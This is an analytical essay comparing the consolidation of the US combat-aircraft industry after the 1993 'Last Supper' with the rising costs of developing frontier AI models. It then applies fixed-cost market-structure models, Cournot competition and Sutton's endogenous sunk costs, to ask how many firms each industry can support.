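In the autumn of 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the largest defence contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. According to USNI Blog's *A Smaller Toolbox*, which quotes a 1997 Washington Post account, Perry told the executives that budget cuts would endanger at least half the companies making combat jets, missiles and satellites, and urged them to combine. Norman Augustine, the author of the cost law, attended as head of Martin Marietta and named the evening the "Last Supper".

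Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* reports that Aspin and Perry refused to choose which companies would survive and left that to the market. Perry later said, "We expect defense companies to go out of business ..."

The Pentagon encouraged mergers by letting the merging companies charge some of their restructuring costs, such as closing plants and laying off staff, to their government contracts if it expected to save more than it paid. Critics called this "payoffs for layoffs". The arrangement gave a struggling company a reason to sell itself to a competitor instead of closing.

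Five of the eight prime contractors for combat aircraft disappeared in a little over four years. Lockheed bought General Dynamics' fighter division, which made the F-16, in early 1993. Northrop bought Grumman, the Navy's main fighter supplier since the 1930s, in the spring of 1994, and completed its purchase of LTV that summer. Boeing bought Rockwell's aerospace and defence divisions in 1996 and then merged with McDonnell Douglas, the maker of the F-15 and the F/A-18.

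The most famous merger of the period, between Lockheed and Augustine's Martin Marietta, did not change this count because Martin Marietta was not one of the eight.

In July 1997, Northrop Grumman agreed to sell itself to Lockheed Martin, which would have left two primes. The Pentagon and the Justice Department objected, and the government blocked the deal. Officials had encouraged companies to merge four years earlier, but now thought the mergers had gone far enough. The number of primes has stayed at three since then, partly because of that decision. Perry himself later said the country would have been better off with more, smaller companies than with a few large ones.

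### Budget cuts, encouragement or cost

The dinner was at most part of the reason for the mergers. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that defence companies had been merging and selling divisions since 1986, and Lockheed had bought General Dynamics' fighter division months before the dinner. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025), a paper from Vanderbilt University, argues that the industry was already shrinking because of lower budgets and the same financial pressures and foreign competition that affected manufacturing in general, though the Pentagon may have sped up the mergers and discouraged some antitrust scrutiny.

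The evidence for budget cuts as a cause is stronger. The US defence budget fell by more than 15% between 1991 and 1996, with particularly deep cuts to spending on new equipment, according to WBUR's *The Last Supper* (2023). A Boston Consulting Group study cited by the Department of Defense found that defence companies spent $10–11 billion a year on mergers and acquisitions during downturns in military spending, compared with $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after the September 2001 attacks. This comparison probably overstates the effect of budgets, because by 2001 many of the obvious mergers had already happened and the government had shown that it would block at least some of the rest.

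Other weapons provide a better test. If the rising price of fighters had been the main cause, makers of cheaper and simpler equipment should have been less affected. The Department of Defense counted the suppliers in ten categories of weapon:

| Category | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
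| Military trucks and other wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| All ten categories added together | 62 | 31 | 25 |

(The totals count a company once for each category it supplies.)

The number of suppliers fell in all ten categories of military equipment between 1990 and 1998, including trucks and torpedoes as well as fighters. The obvious candidate for a shared cause is a cut in the defense budget, which pays for all of them. However, the number of aircraft suppliers fell by 63%, compared with an average of 48% in the other nine categories. Part of the fall may therefore have a cause specific to aircraft, although the number of missile makers fell by an even larger percentage.

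The most likely aircraft-specific cause is the cost of new programmes. In the early 1980s the Pentagon was planning new fighters for both the Air Force and the Navy. Lorell recounts that in 1983 the Navy gave up on its new fighter as too expensive and decided to upgrade its existing aircraft and buy a new attack aircraft instead. Because of high development costs and other demands on the budget, the Pentagon could afford at most one new fighter and one new attack aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s. At least eight companies were competing for the two contracts, and people in the industry already expected some of the losers to leave the business. This happened during Ronald Reagan's military build-up, so a shrinking budget cannot be the explanation.

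The F-35 took this further. Its three versions would once have been separate aircraft, and three different companies could have won the contracts. Combining them was intended to save money, but it also meant that losing one competition could threaten a company's survival. McDonnell Douglas, the leading US fighter maker from the 1960s to the 1980s, lost in November 1996, and Lorell says that the defeat led directly to its takeover by Boeing.

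Clear cases of companies leaving while budgets were high are hard to find. The best is probably Fairchild, the maker of the A-10 attack aircraft, which left the business in 1987, near the height of the Reagan build-up. The immediate reason was that the Air Force had cancelled the T-46 trainer, Fairchild's only new aircraft in development. This fits RAND's account of a company running out of designs, but it is weak evidence about rising costs, because trainers are among the cheapest military jets.

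The evidence partly supports the argument's second premise, that cost growth reduced the number of aircraft makers. Over several decades, expensive development probably reduced the number of separate programmes, and so the number of companies they could sustain. But most of the fall came in a few years when the customer cut its spending and encouraged its suppliers to merge. Without the budget cuts, the number of companies might still have fallen below eight by now, but there is no good reason to think it would have reached three by 1997.

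The period since then is also evidence against a simple rule linking cost to the number of companies. In 2003, Birkler and colleagues warned that the drones and converted airliners then planned would not sustain all three prime contractors beyond the end of the decade without a major new combat aircraft. The Pentagon started no new crewed fighter in that time, yet all three companies survived. Northrop Grumman won the contract for a new stealth bomber in 2015, and Boeing won the F-47 fighter contract in March 2025, more than 23 years after losing the F-35 to Lockheed Martin.

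RAND's two-to-four-year limit does not readily explain how Boeing remained a credible competitor for so long. Boeing had upgrades to older fighters and several drones to work on, and RAND's study left out classified programmes, which may have been important. It was also a large company with other sources of income, and a diversified company can afford to wait much longer for its next programme than a specialist can. In 2001, military aircraft brought in less than a quarter of revenue at each of the three primes.

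### What consolidation did to prices

The Department of Defense acknowledges that studies have not found a strong correlation between consolidation and the price of weapons programmes. CSIS still thinks prices rose, as would be expected with fewer sellers.

The most careful of these studies is *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, by the economists Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan (2020). They combined Pentagon contract records with data on the mergers between 1985 and 2001, and compared how contracting changed in markets where mergers had raised concentration by different amounts. Where concentration rose, the Pentagon awarded more of its spending without competition or after receiving only one bid, and moved from fixed-price contracts towards cost-plus ones. But Carril and Duggan found no significant rise in the cost of large weapon systems.

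The Pentagon is often the only customer, which may limit how much contractors charge, because one that overcharges has nobody else to sell to. If so, having a single buyer (a monopsony) protects fairly well against high prices when there are few sellers. Customers in an industry with many buyers, each with little bargaining power, would not have the same protection.

The finding doesn't rule out a moderate price increase, which would be hard to detect because weapons differ so much from one generation to the next. If the mergers saved money by closing half-empty factories, as the Pentagon hoped, those savings could also have hidden an increase in profit margins. Weapons might then have cost less with the same savings and more competition.

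The fall in competition is easier to see. Between 2012 and 2021, the Pentagon awarded an average of 54% of its contract spending competitively. For major weapons and their related equipment, the share has historically been only 15–40%. Mergers are not the only reason this share is low. Once the Pentagon has chosen an aircraft, it usually has to buy more copies and upgrades from the company that designed it.

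When fixed costs are high, adding a second producer can raise the total cost, because the buyer pays some of those fixed costs twice. In 2001, RAND studied having two companies build the F-35 and concluded that the likely savings from competition would not cover the extra cost of dividing production.

### What it did to innovation

The effect on new technology is potentially more serious, and harder to measure. Economists have long disagreed about it, because a company with strong rivals has more reason to innovate but earns smaller profits to pay for research. To study the question, Lorell divided the history of combat aircraft into five technological eras (biplanes, propeller monoplanes, subsonic jets, supersonic jets and stealth) and looked at which companies began each one.

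Most of the breakthroughs came from second-rank contractors, new entrants, or leading companies moving into a type of aircraft they had not specialised in. The companies that had dominated the previous era rarely made them.

Stealth is the clearest example. In the mid-1970s, the leading fighter makers were McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics. Lockheed and Northrop had largely lost their place in the fighter market and were smaller than most of their rivals, but both took a chance on stealth. Lockheed won the competition for an experimental stealth aircraft, which led to the F-117, and Northrop won the stealth bomber contract in 1981.

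When the Air Force asked for designs for its next fighter in 1985, seven companies responded. It chose Lockheed and Northrop to lead the two competing teams. Lorell cites one account that the Air Force rejected McDonnell Douglas's design as too conservative and not stealthy enough. By 1990 Lockheed and Northrop, previously outsiders, had arguably become the industry's leaders. In 1991 Lockheed won the contract for the fighter, now called the F-22.

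If there had been only two companies in 1975, they would probably have been the two that were doing well with conventional fighters. Lorell cites the 1920s as an example of what can happen with so few companies. Curtiss and Boeing dominated American fighter development in that decade, and progress nearly stopped.

But military orders were also very low in the 1920s, which might explain the stagnation just as well. Lorell writes that the history "suggests, but does not prove" that having many contractors encourages breakthroughs. Five eras are a small sample, and he chose their boundaries by judgement. Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. If two of eight companies are dominant, one would expect most breakthroughs to come from the other six even if all eight were equally inventive.

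But even if the companies were equally inventive, fewer of them would mean fewer independent attempts at something new. Cheap entry seems to have rescued the industry after the 1920s. When demand recovered in the 1930s, new companies arrived with new designs. By 2003, however, Lorell regarded the barriers to entering the fighter business as almost insurmountable.

### New companies and uncrewed aircraft

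Between 1945 and 2003, no company joined RAND's list of prime contractors for combat aircraft. But the list left out companies that were entering the industry by building drones. General Atomics had been building the Predator since the 1990s and was already working on a larger successor when RAND published its study. RAND mentioned both aircraft in a footnote, as designs from companies other than the traditional prime contractors.

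Official counts can miss newcomers in the same way. The Department of Defense's table lists only Boeing and Lockheed Martin as suppliers of expendable rockets in 2020. SpaceX was launching military satellites by then, but its Falcon 9 was partly reusable and so did not fit the category.

Uncrewed aircraft have since come much closer to doing a fighter's work. In April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril, which was founded in 2017, to build and test the first versions of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft. They beat Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, the three companies that had seemed to have the market to themselves. Both aircraft first flew in the second half of 2025.

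Neither company had to design a crewed fighter to enter the market. RAND estimated that the early drone programmes were typically about a tenth the size of major crewed aircraft programmes, and the Air Force expects each new drone to cost roughly a tenth as much as the next crewed fighter. The companies could therefore start without the design organisation and decades of experience that a crewed fighter requires. The Air Force still chose one of the old prime contractors for the F-47.

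How much the entry of General Atomics and Anduril matters depends on what the drones are used for. If they only accompany crewed fighters, still only three companies can build a fighter, and the two entrants are successful suppliers of a different product. If drones take over most of the fighting, the high cost of crewed aircraft will have protected the three prime contractors only until a cheaper kind of aircraft could do the job.

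## What frontier AI models cost to develop

An aircraft company that wanted to stay in the fighter business had to keep paying its design team between contracts. Similarly, a frontier AI developer must keep funding research to have a competitive next model. The best-known estimates of AI costs leave out most of this spending because they cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. The cost of final runs has grown more slowly than developers' total spending.

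### What the money pays for

Before a model's final training run, a developer tests ideas at different scales, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of final runs with everything that three companies spent on computing power for research and development. Their article, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, appeared in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry's costs and computing power.

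| Company | Period | Research computing | Final runs | Final runs as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |

For every dollar they spent on final training runs, these companies spent $3 to $9 on other research computing. OpenAI's total is an Epoch estimate, while the two Chinese companies disclosed theirs when they listed in Hong Kong. The share MiniMax spent on final runs is the least certain, because about 40% of its final-run spending went on one video model, and estimates for that model range from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, the share falls to about 12%.

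Staff are the other large cost. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the development cost of four models from 2020 to 2023, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Chips and other hardware made up 47–67% of the cost, research staff 29–49% (including their shares in the company), and electricity 2–6%. The breakdown does not list data separately, but part of its cost is in the computing bill because developers use existing models to generate training material.

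The hardware share covers only the part of the chips' working life that a model uses up, and buying the equipment costs far more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, with servers making up 60% of the total cost. If everything in it lasted five years, a three-month training run that used the whole site would account for about $2.1 billion of these costs. Someone has to raise the $38 billion first, but it doesn't have to be the developer, which can rent the site.

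### How to price a training run

Training consists of an enormous number of additions and multiplications. To price a run, Denain and Wu divide the number of operations by what one chip actually performs in an hour, which gives chip-hours, and multiply by the price of a chip-hour:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that it achieves. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

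Take a run of 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% for the main part of training and a price of $1.50–$3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% and $2:

- Each chip performs 247 trillion operations a second, or 8.9 × 10¹⁷ an hour.
- The run takes 112 million chip-hours, which is 47 days on 100,000 chips.
- At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $225 million.

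This estimate is accurate only to within a factor of about two. The most favourable values in those ranges give $120 million, and the least favourable give $560 million.

Cost also depends on the kind of training. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This uses chips inefficiently because the model generates its attempts one token at a time. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5–20% for this stage in one place and 1–10% in another. At 10%, the same 10²⁶ operations would cost $560 million even at $2 per chip-hour. As developers do more reinforcement learning, the number of operations becomes a worse guide to cost.

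### The billion-dollar forecast

The standard historical estimate of training costs comes from a 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues, which covered 45 models that were among the ten most computation-heavy when released. For each model, they worked out how many chips the developer used and for how long. They then added up the cost of wear on those chips, a further 23% for the network connecting them, and electricity. They estimate that costs grew 2.4-fold a year, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1.

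As a check, they repeated the exercise with the prices cloud companies charge to rent chips. This roughly doubled the estimates but barely changed the growth rate, which was about 2.5. The rate therefore seems fairly robust, though any single dollar figure depends heavily on the method.

Cottier and colleagues concluded that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, making them too expensive for all but the best-funded organisations. Dario Amodei expected much faster growth, saying in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years.

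The record cost so far is below both forecasts, although the first could still come true. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch's database up to July 2026, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars at 2023 prices, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. GPT-4's often-quoted cost of over $100 million comes from a different method, so multiplying it by ten would overstate the record. The record has grown about 2.0-fold a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, which is at the bottom of the 2024 study's range.

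At that pace, the record will pass $1 billion by the end of 2027 if it was at least $350 million in July 2026. At the older rate of 2.4 times a year, $270 million would have been enough. If "by 2027" means the start of the year, the record needed to be $650–700 million in July 2026, which is less likely but possible. Amodei's figure of $10 billion was at least ten times too high, unless a developer has kept a very large run secret.

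Secrecy is a problem for all these estimates. Developers rarely disclose how much computation they use, Epoch has cost figures for only some models, and an undisclosed run could already hold the record. The known error, however, is overestimation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the computation behind the company's Claude models had typically been too high. He reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

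By the calculation above, such a model costs about $225 million or less to train, or perhaps $560 million if reinforcement learning dominates. That total includes reinforcement learning, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out on the forum LessWrong. A reply there adds that the largest models, such as Claude Mythos, may have used more compute, since the claim covers only "most" models. Anthropic may also not be typical. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish commented that the company thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

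Thousands of companies could come up with a few hundred million dollars. If the final training run were the whole cost of developing a frontier model, it would be hard to see why only a handful of companies would build one.

### What developers spend in 2026

Anthropic made some of its accounts public when it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. It spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter alone it spent $9.9 billion. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* compares this with $433 million in the whole of 2023, and puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year.

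Some of the recent jump came from a shortage of chips. About $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term commitments, which cost much more than the same computing power under a multi-year contract, according to the filing as reported in 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). A company that planned further ahead or predicted its growth better could have paid less.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, explains that most of Anthropic's third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion was an accounting charge, which arose because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable. The operating loss was $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributes the net loss largely to computing costs. That can't be right, because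 the company's total operating expenses were $17.5 billion, against $17 billion of revenue.

Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. On those figures, the company became one of the leading developers by spending about $10 billion of investors' money and covering its other costs with payments from customers. That $10 billion is a tenth of what the Pentagon expects to spend developing the F-35.

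Future commitments are much larger. According to Nolan, Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and Rubio-Licht reports that about $448 billion of this is due before the end of 2030. That averages roughly $105 billion a year, about the cost of one F-35 development programme.

The other developers' accounts are less complete. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than its annualised revenue, which was just over $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, disclosed in its share prospectus that Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two groups of data centres, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel it.

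The SpaceX contract suggests that the cost of a data centre is not entirely sunk, because a company that builds one for its own models can rent spare capacity to a competitor, at least while chips are scarce. An aircraft company with an empty fighter factory had nobody to rent it to. AI companies still cannot recover the money they spend on failed experiments.

### Research and serving

These totals all combine the cost of developing models with the cost of the computing power that answers customers' questions. Serving costs grow with sales, while research is a fixed cost that a new competitor would have to match.

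The clearest figure for research computing at a leading developer is still Epoch's $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024. The share of spending that goes to research computing varies a good deal between companies. At Z.ai it was 58%, according to Epoch figures reproduced in Awesome Capital (2026). The same source puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion on computing for research and serving combined.

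If half of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill went on research, that would be about $5 billion in three months, or $20 billion a year, excluding staff. A $225 million training run would be less than 5% of one quarter's spending on research computing. The 50% is a guess, but even at 20% the company would be spending about $8 billion a year on research computing, more than 35 times the cost of that run.

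If development costs limit the number of frontier developers, the limit comes from research programmes that cost billions of dollars a year. These programmes resemble RAND's minimum viable firm more closely than training runs do.

### How the same ability gets cheaper

Part of that research goes towards algorithmic progress, the improvements in method that make training more efficient. Measuring it requires knowing when two models are equally able, which is difficult because tests go out of date. Within a year or two the best models get nearly everything on a test right, so it can no longer distinguish between them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models and tests from different years on a single scale, linking the tests through models that had taken more than one. They then compared how much computation models of different dates needed to reach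 the same score, and estimate that the requirement falls about sixfold a year, halving roughly every four and a half months. Goldstein and Salib cite an older estimate of a halving every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year.

The table starts from a frontier model that costs $225 million to train. The second column assumes that the cost of the best model grows 2.4-fold a year. The other two columns give the cost of matching the original model later, assuming the price of computation stays the same.

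| Years later | Training the new best model | Matching the original, at sixfold a year | Matching the original, at 2.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $225 million | $225 million | $225 million |
| 1 | $540 million | $38 million | $80 million |
| 2 | $1.3 billion | $6 million | $28 million |
| 3 | $3.1 billion | $1 million | $10 million |

Both trends can continue together because a developer that finds a way to train the same model for a sixth of the price generally spends as much as before, or more, and gets a better model. With methods six times as efficient and 2.4 times the money, its next training run has about 14 times the effective computation of the last one. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of that gain comes from the methods. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the state of the field in 2026, gives a similar estimate, attributing perhaps 60–80% of all AI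 progress to better methods.

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls over time, whereas for fighters it hardly changed between 1950 and 1977. This is probably the biggest difference between the two. On these numbers, a company can match last year's AI performance for a fraction of last year's cost, so it can still develop a good model even if rising costs keep it from developing the best one.

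Catching up may cost more than the table implies, for two reasons. First, some improvements work only at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each token. In the example, it saves 10% of the computation in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A measured efficiency gain of sixfold a year at the frontier could therefore be much smaller for a company with a small budget.

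The table also covers only the cost of the final run. A company repeating last year's work also pays for staff, experiments and failed attempts, though fewer than the company that did it first. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs, since they can skip much of the exploration. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

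Better methods don't clearly reduce costs for the leading AI companies. They make each run more productive, but the experiments needed to find them are a large part of research spending, and the continued search for improvements keeps total spending high.

### Growth rates compared

Doubling times show the gap between AI and aircraft cost growth most clearly. A cost that grows by a factor of g each year doubles every ln 2 ÷ ln g years.

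| Cost | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing bill since 2023 | 4-fold | 6 months |
| OpenAI's computing bill | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Largest training runs since 2016 | 2.4-fold | 9.5 months |
| Most expensive run since GPT-4 | 2.0-fold | 12 months |
| Minimum viable aircraft firm, 1992–2003 | 9–16% | 5–8 years |
| Fighter prices by Augustine's Law | 14.9% | 5 years |
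| Fighter prices after inflation, Johnstone's estimate for 1949–2019 | 6.6% | 11 years |

The first two rows include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate the growth of research spending by an unknown amount. Even the slowest-growing AI cost in the table doubles about five times as fast as Augustine's Law, and 11 times as fast as Johnstone's better estimate. The fairest comparison is probably between research programmes and design teams, where the gap is also large, though RAND's two figures for design teams aren't strictly comparable.

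Augustine joked that the defence budget would buy only one aircraft in 2054. The AI equivalent is a single training run that costs as much as the US economy produces in a year, and the same formula gives the date. US output is about $33 trillion a year, based on the figure in clawdbytes (2026), a summary of an Epoch newsletter, that $1 trillion is 3% of it. If output grows 4% a year, and the cost of the largest run starts at $400 million, a plausible value within Epoch's "hundreds of millions", and grows 2.4-fold a year, the cost would equal US output after ln(33 trillion ÷ 400 million) ÷ (ln 2.4 − ln 1.04) ≈ 11.3 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 13.5 years, in about 2040.

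| Cost in 2026 | Yearly growth | Equals US output in |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million, the largest run | 2.4-fold | about 2040 |
| $1 billion, if the largest run is a secret one | 2.4-fold | about 2039 |
| $400 million, the largest run | 2.0-fold | about 2044 |
| $40 billion, Anthropic's computing bill at its latest rate | 4-fold | about 2031 |

These dates are all within 13 years of each other. They aren't forecasts, because no economy could spend its entire output on training a model and the growth in training costs has to slow well before then. But the calculation does show that this growth can't last even half as long as the growth in fighter costs already has.

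The supply of chips may slow this growth much sooner. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and that total capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. The leading developers can therefore grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If they started with a quarter of the total and grew fourfold a year while the total kept growing 2.6-fold, they would be using all of it in a little over three years, and could then grow only as fast as factories made new chips. According to clawdbytes, to keep up fourfold growth, the industry's investment would have to more than double every year from a base of $1 trillion in 2027, which is unsustainable unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

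A slowdown in cost growth would make a forecast that extrapolates the trend less accurate, but it wouldn't necessarily help small developers. If a chip shortage causes the slowdown, the companies that already have contracts for chips will be in the best position.

### What users pay

The price of using a model is the counterpart of a fighter's unit cost. Epoch AI found that the price per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied widely by task. At Johnstone's recent rate of increase, fighter prices would have risen about 8% over the same two years.

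Prices were still falling in 2026, but the effect on what customers paid was much smaller. Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, cheaper new versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so the average reduction was a little over 3% in three months. Epoch instead tracks the price of a fixed ability, as if a customer kept using a model as good as GPT-4 and looked for the cheapest supplier. Anthropic's customers often move to a better model when one appears, and the better model is usually not the cheapest.

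Models that reason at length before answering, and agents that work for hours on their own, use far more tokens because they can turn one request into thousands of steps. A finished piece of work can therefore become more expensive even as the price per token falls.

Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an April 2026 business newsletter article, argues that the cost of producing an answer no longer sets its price. A developer that owns or has rented its chips will keep them running anyway, and electricity costs little by comparison. But when chips are scarce, answering one customer uses capacity that the developer could have sold to another, so the real cost of an answer is what the other customer would have paid. The article gives this as one reason for Anthropic to offer its Mythos model at first only to a limited group of companies that can pay well, and predicts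 that Anthropic will charge more for Claude.

The world's capacity to run AI agents is growing, partly because newer chips are better suited to the work. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power in general grew 2.6-fold, so a given amount of computing power could run nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Prices would have dropped sharply if demand had stayed the same, but Epoch found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

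## When high fixed costs limit the number of firms

A company can afford an enormous fixed cost if it sells enough to recover it. Rising development costs therefore drive companies out only if they grow faster than customer spending, or if competition leaves too little profit to cover them. Economists' simple formula for how many firms can survive roughly reproduces the fall in US fighter makers from 16 to three, but this is probably a coincidence.

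### The basic formula

Suppose customers spend a total of S a year on a product, whatever its price. N identical firms make it, and each pays a fixed cost F every year to stay in business. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where customers buy everything the firms make. Economists call this Cournot competition.

A firm that makes one more copy earns the price of that copy, but the extra supply also lowers the price of everything else it sells. The larger its share of the market, the more it loses this way. If a copy sells for p and costs c to make, a firm with 1/N of the market stops expanding when:

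p × (1 − 1/N) = c

So 1/N of the price is profit. Each firm's sales are S/N, which makes its yearly profit S/N × 1/N, or S/N², before it pays the fixed cost. New firms can enter as long as this profit is at least F, so the market supports:

N = √(S/F)

If S is 100 and F is 4, five firms survive, each earning exactly enough to pay its fixed cost. A sixth would cut everyone's earnings to 2.8. If F rises to 25, only two survive. If S and F both grow tenfold, the number stays at five. (Real markets round down to a whole number. The formula also fails for a single firm, which could raise its price without limit if customers always spent the same total.)

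The MIT economist Glenn Ellison explained the square root in a 2022 lecture. A bigger market attracts more firms, but each new firm also pushes prices down, so the market has to quadruple to support twice as many. Likewise, fixed costs have to quadruple to halve the number of firms.

The number of firms also depends on how they compete. If they sell identical products and keep undercutting each other, two firms are enough to push the price down to marginal cost, c. Neither can then recover its fixed cost, so only one enters. If many customers don't compare prices, profits shrink more slowly as firms enter, and the market supports more of them. A price war is therefore weak evidence that an industry will keep many firms.

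### Trying it on fighters

A rough test on fighters can use the price of one aircraft as the fixed cost F and assume a constant budget for S. At Johnstone's trend of 6.6% a year after inflation, the price grows by a factor of 1.9 each decade, so the number of firms would fall by a factor of √1.9, or 1.38.

A second version of the test uses the number of aircraft the Pentagon buys, which equals S/F when the aircraft's price stands in for F. The table's third column uses actual fighter orders, from the press account of the RAND study and from CSIS, and starts from the eight firms of 1975.

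| Year | Firms, assuming a constant budget | Firms, using actual orders | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 16 | – | about 16 |
| 1955 | 11.6 | – | 11 |
| 1965 | 8.4 | – | 11 |
| 1975 | 6.1 | 8 | 8 |
| 1985 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 8 |
| 1995 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 5, then 3 by 1997 |
| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 3 |
| 2025 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 3 |

With a constant budget, the formula roughly matches the number of companies in 1955 and the late 1990s. Between those dates it predicts a steady decline, but the real number stayed level for long periods. By 2025 it predicts room for only one company. With actual orders instead of a constant budget, the formula better matches the timing of the 1990s collapse, but it also predicts a recovery to five companies that never happened. A company that has broken up its design team can't easily return when orders pick up.

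Several things suggest the match at the end is luck. It depends on the growth rate, since 5% a year would leave 4.7 firms in 1995 and 8% would leave 2.3. The calculation also starts from a wartime peak, a number of firms that the peacetime market could never support. Finally, the price of an aircraft is not a fixed cost. RAND's estimate for a minimum viable firm is closer to a fixed cost, and it rose between 2.5- and fivefold from 1992 to 2003. With a constant budget, that rise would have cut eight firms to between 3.6 and 5.1, though the mergers may have caused some of it.

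The formula's main assumption, that firms sell side by side in one market and their profits shrink as more of them join, doesn't suit fighters either. In a fighter competition one company wins nearly everything, and its profit depends mainly on its contract with the Pentagon. If the budget provides a yearly profit of P, each of N equal competitors can expect P/N on average, so the market supports P/F firms. This formula has no square root, so doubling the fixed cost F halves the number of firms. Starting from 16 firms in 1945, the same 6.6% growth would have left two-thirds of a firm by 1995, which is a much worse estimate than the original formula gives, even though this version suits fighters better.

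### Fixed costs that firms choose

So far F has been a cost that firms can't control. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (2007, first published in 1991), the economist John Sutton treats this as one of two cases. In the first, technology sets the fixed cost. A steel plant, for example, has to be a certain size to work at all. In the second, firms choose to spend more on research or advertising so that customers will prefer their product.

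Whether technology or the firms themselves set the fixed cost matters most when a market grows. If technology sets it, a larger market has room for more firms. But if firms choose how much to spend, a larger market also increases the reward for having the best product. When one firm spends more, the others have to match it, so the added revenue covers higher fixed costs instead of supporting new entrants.

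Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, work through an example based on Sutton's equations. The minimum fixed cost is 101, and doubling a product's quality takes about four times the spending. Below a market size of about 1,000, extra quality isn't worth the money. Above it, the contest begins. Solving their equations for markets of different sizes, and allowing fractions of a firm, gives:

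| Market size | Firms if the fixed cost stays at 101 | Firms if they compete on quality | Fixed cost per firm when they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 404 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 101 |
| 2,000 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 247 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 2.7 | about 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 31.5 | 2.6 | about 14,500 |

When the market grows a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of firms falls slightly and each firm's fixed cost rises more than 140-fold. Customers still gain, because quality improves nearly tenfold while the price rises about 10%.

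However large the market becomes, the number of firms settles at a limit that depends only on how expensive quality is. If doubling quality takes 2^γ times the spending, the limit is the solution of N + 1/N = 2 + γ/2:

| Spending needed to double quality | Firms in a very large market |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 3.4 |
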